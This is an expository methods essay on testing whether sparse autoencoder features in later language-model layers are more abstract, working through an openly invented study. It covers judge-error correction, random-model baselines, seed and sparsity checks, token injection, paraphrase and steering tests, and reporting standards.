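Another random draw of 100 features would give slightly different counts. If $p$ is the observed share and $n$ the number of features, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At layer 20 the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42/100}$, or about 10 points either way, so the judge would probably label between 48% and 68% of all features in the dictionary as abstract. The margin at layer 3 is about 6 points. The margin for the gap between the two layers is 12 points, which puts the gap between 34 and 58 points.

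Random variation in which features were drawn therefore can't explain the gap. But this formula only works for a random draw. If the researchers had picked the features with the best labels, we couldn't use it to infer anything about the dictionary.

### Rating error

The judge will also make mistakes. Sensitivity and specificity now describe how often it recognises truly abstract features and how often it rejects the rest. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. The observed share consists of true positives and false positives:

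$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \text{true})$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade answers. These are the results for the invented study under two assumptions about the judge at layer 20:

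| Layer | Observed share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 58% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 20 | 58% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 45% |

At layer 3, where abstract features are rare, about ten of the 12 "abstract" ratings are mistakes.

### Why error that varies with depth matters most

If the judge is equally accurate at both layers, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That factor is 0.7 here, so a true gap of 66 points appears as 46.

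This relation does not hold if accuracy changes with depth. If specificity at layer 20 is 0.6, the true gap is 42 points. The uncorrected gap of 46 is then nearly right by luck, while a correction that uses the layer 3 specificity for both layers gives 66, so correcting with the wrong error rates can be less accurate than not correcting at all.

The trend would vanish completely only if specificity at layer 20 fell to about 0.43, meaning the judge labeled 57% of the non-abstract features there as abstract. That is a high error rate, but late prediction features like the one for "hair" could cause some of the errors.

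Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem for judges that compare the accuracy of two language models. The bias from sharing one correction between the models is proportional to $1/J$, where $J$ is the denominator of the correction formula. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, $J$ was much lower for one model's answers than for the other's, and using a shared correction gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each group, which in a layer study would be each layer, along with the difference and its uncertainty.

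### Measuring the judge's errors

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, researchers need validation features whose true status they know. They have to establish that status by testing the features on rewritten texts, because another opinion about the labels isn't enough.

The validation set adds uncertainty of its own. Let $\alpha$ be sensitivity, $\beta$ specificity and $\rho$ the corrected share, and let the set contain $m$ abstract features and $r$ others. The variance that Edwards and colleagues give for the corrected share is

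$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\rho^2}{m} + \frac{\beta(1-\beta)(1-\rho)^2}{r}\right]$$

With 50 validation features of each kind at each layer, the 69% at layer 20 has a margin of error of 18 points. If specificity there is 0.6, the corrected figure is 45%, with a margin of error of 33 points, and the gap between layers is 42 points, give or take 36. In that case, the invented study still finds a rise, but its estimate of the size is very imprecise.

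If only 3% of features at layer 3 are abstract, researchers would have to test about 1,750 features to find 50 abstract ones. Sensitivity hardly matters at this layer, because lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 only raises the corrected share from 3% to 4%. Researchers should spend most of their effort there on features that are not abstract, since these determine specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes an adaptive way to divide validation labels so that the final interval is as short as possible.

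The main problem with using a judge in a layer study is that its accuracy may differ between layers, so validating it once isn't enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) validated GPT-5.4 once as a judge of whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The researchers measured a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 on 164 pairs and used them to correct results for 65,704. They list constant accuracy as an assumption, which may be reasonable for one large collection of similar items.

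### Subtracting the random model's trend

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the researchers repeat the analysis on a model with the same architecture and random weights, and the judge's share rises from 12% at layer 3 to 30% at layer 20. Heap and colleagues found no rise in token entropy in random models, but a judge's ratings could behave differently. Subtracting this 18-point rise from the original 46 points leaves an excess of 28 points. This figure combines four sampled shares, so its margin is 16 points, and the excess could be anywhere from 12 to 44 points.

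The random model also helps to estimate the judge's errors. It has probably learned no abstract features, so nearly every "abstract" rating the judge gives its features is a mistake. This suggests a specificity of 0.88 at layer 3 and 0.70 at layer 20. With those values and a sensitivity of 0.8, the corrected share of abstract features in the trained model is 0% at layer 3 and 56% at layer 20.

The rise is 56 points instead of 28 because subtraction takes away too much when rating error is the cause. Subtraction removes 30 points at layer 20 as if every feature there could be a false positive, although the truly abstract ones can't be. It also ignores the abstract features the judge missed. Researchers can report both figures but shouldn't correct for rating error and then subtract the same errors again.

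The random model's specificity may not apply to the trained model, whose late prediction features could be easier to mistake for abstract ones. For instance, the two models can't both have a specificity of 0.6 at layer 20, because applying that value to the random model's 30% gives a corrected share of −25%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this means the error rates don't fit the data. The trained model therefore needs its own validation features.

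### Results that would sink the claim

The numbers so far were computed with the two existing SAEs, so the researchers next need to retrain both with the same width and at several matched values of L0. A single value may suit one layer and not the other. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows the effect of a badly chosen L0 on artificial data in which 11 features are active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features together, which damaged all of its features. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also learned some mixtures, but many of its features were still correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) accordingly advises setting L0 high, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times the best guess. The claim fails if the gap disappears at matched settings or changes sign within a reasonable range of L0.

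The next step is to repeat the comparison with SAEs trained from several random seeds, because Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs can share as few as 30% of their features. With 100 features sampled per layer, sampling alone would make the gap vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so gaps between 38 and 54 across five seeds would not be a concern. If the gaps were 46, 20 and −5, the claim would fail because the result would depend on which SAE the researchers trained.

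Early layers could also look more token-level partly because they contain more features that would not reappear with a different seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and identified unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Unstable features were also less common in deeper layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2.

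Suppose that in the invented study, 40 of the 100 features at layer 3 and 10 of the 100 at layer 20 are unstable, and that none of the unstable features are abstract. Among the stable features, 12 of 60 (20%) are then abstract at layer 3 and 58 of 90 (64%) at layer 20. The gap shrinks only from 46 to 44 points, so even this large difference in stability would not explain the trend.

Token injection then tests whether the 58 features at layer 20 are really abstract. Suppose typical tokens activate 40 of them in unrelated text, while unrelated tokens in the same places do not. At layer 3, typical tokens activate 4 of the 12. Excluding these features leaves 18% at layer 20 and 8% at layer 3, and the gap of 10 points is barely larger than its margin of 9. The researchers could then no longer claim a large rise. They should also test some features that the judge rejected, because otherwise they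 can find features wrongly accepted as abstract but not those wrongly rejected.

Paraphrases are a better test for topic features, which injection can wrongly class as token-driven. If the features at layer 20 are abstract, they should stay active when someone rewrites the text in other words or another language, and more reliably than features at layer 3. The claim fails if the two layers do equally well, or if the layer 20 features stay active only in paraphrases that keep the typical words.

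An intervention tests whether the model uses the features. For each of the 58, the researchers could steer with the feature and with 19 random directions of the same length, and measure an outcome that the label predicts. A feature with no special effect would have a larger effect than all 19 one time in 20, so about three of the 58 should do so by chance. If only three or four do, the researchers have no evidence that the model uses these features as labeled. The features could still be abstract in content, because this test only measures use.

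Random directions are needed as a comparison because almost any disturbance can change a model's behaviour, as Lin and colleagues found with jailbreak defence. Other active features from the same SAE are a stricter comparison. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of SAE features on multiple-choice questions, the selected features changed the model's answer margin more than random active features did at some positions in the prompt, but less at another (0.154 against 0.237). After adjustment for the size and context of the intervention, the selected features had a clear advantage at only one position.

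### Wording that fits the evidence

The table sets out the minimum evidence for each of the five statements that a layer chart can seem to support.

| Statement | Minimum evidence | Alternative it rules out | Wording that stays within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in later layers sound more abstract | Random features from each layer, one labelling procedure, a judge that can't see the layer, and error rates for each layer | Hand-picked examples, or a judge that is more lenient with late features | "More labels at layer 20 than at layer 3 describe a meaning." |
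| Later features respond to more varied tokens | Token entropy on the same texts, with matched width and L0 and several seeds | Different SAE settings, or one unusual SAE | "Features at layer 20 fire on a wider range of tokens." |
| Later features depend on more context | Token injection with unrelated tokens as a control, or the same words in different contexts | A fixed list of words that explains the firings equally well at both depths | "Typical tokens alone activate fewer features at layer 20." |
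| Training produced the trend | The same measure at both layers of a re-randomized model | The architecture and the text | "The measure rises 28 points more in the trained model than in the random one." |
| The model uses these features as their labels describe | Interventions on an outcome the label predicts, compared with random directions of the same length and with raising the logit of a single word | Any disturbance of that size, or the promotion of one word | "Steering with these features changes this outcome more than the controls do." |

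A study could establish all five statements without showing that features in later layers are abstract. A late feature might have a broad label, fire on varied tokens, depend on context, result from training and affect the output, but still respond to a style of writing. To call these features abstract, the researchers also need the paraphrase results and results from texts that contain the typical words without their usual meaning.

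### What a study should report

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a short disclosure for any causal claim. Researchers should say whether the claim is causal, how they identify the cause and what they have to assume. They should also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined closely had a section on these assumptions. In a further audit of 30 papers, two coders working mainly from titles and abstracts also found none.

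Lin and Liu list four assumptions for SAEs: the dictionary recovers the model's own directions, its features don't split into simpler ones, each feature has a single meaning, and the dictionary contains everything relevant. A layer claim can sometimes hold when these assumptions are false, if they fail to the same degree at both depths. A study should therefore report anything that would reveal a difference between the depths: each SAE's width, L0, reconstruction error and number of dead features, the results for each seed, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity at each layer.

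The invented study could then summarise its main result: "A judge that could not see the layer rated 12 of 100 random features as abstract at layer 3 and 58 of 100 at layer 20. The rise was 28 points larger than in a random model (95% interval 12 to 44)." If the judge's accuracy at layer 20 was unknown, the next sentence should include that fact and the specificity at which the trend would vanish.

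### The cost of checking

A defender of layer claims can fairly object that hardly anyone has the resources to run all these checks. Testing two layers in a trained and a random model, with five seeds and three values of L0, takes 60 SAEs, and testing every layer of a 26-layer model takes 780. Requiring this would stop small groups from publishing useful observations. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, share some of this concern. They want guidelines for auditing interpretability research to set only minimal requirements, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

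Most of the compute goes into training SAEs, though, and some of the best tests don't require training one. Ma and colleagues needed about an hour on one GPU to find 100 candidate features and run token injection on them, and about two more hours to search for counterexamples. At that rate, testing layers 3 and 20 takes about six hours.

Exploratory work can use public SAEs with matched settings. It needs a random sample of features, a judge that isn't told which layer each feature comes from, a margin of error and a small check of the judge's specificity at each depth. Token injection on any feature presented as an example would also take little effort. With these checks, researchers can responsibly report that labels become more abstract and suggest what to test next, but they shouldn't claim that training caused the trend or that the model uses the features.

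A safety audit needs more checking, because someone may decide to release a model based on it. An audit that relies on the general claim that features at a certain depth are abstract needs the full set of checks, run on the audited model with texts like those in the audit. Even then, the general claim is weak evidence about any particular feature. In the invented study, a feature at layer 20 that the judge labels abstract has a 95% chance of being abstract if the judge's specificity is 0.9, but only a 62% chance if it is 0.6.

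An auditor worried about one feature, such as one labelled "strategic manipulation", should therefore test that feature directly with token injection, paraphrases and an intervention with random controls. This takes far less work than validating a layer chart and is more informative. If the feature doesn't fire, the auditor needs further checks before treating that as reassuring. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring how often a feature fires when its concept is present, because absorption can leave gaps in what it detects. The auditor would also need SAEs trained with other seeds, since a single dictionary may lack a feature for the behaviour.
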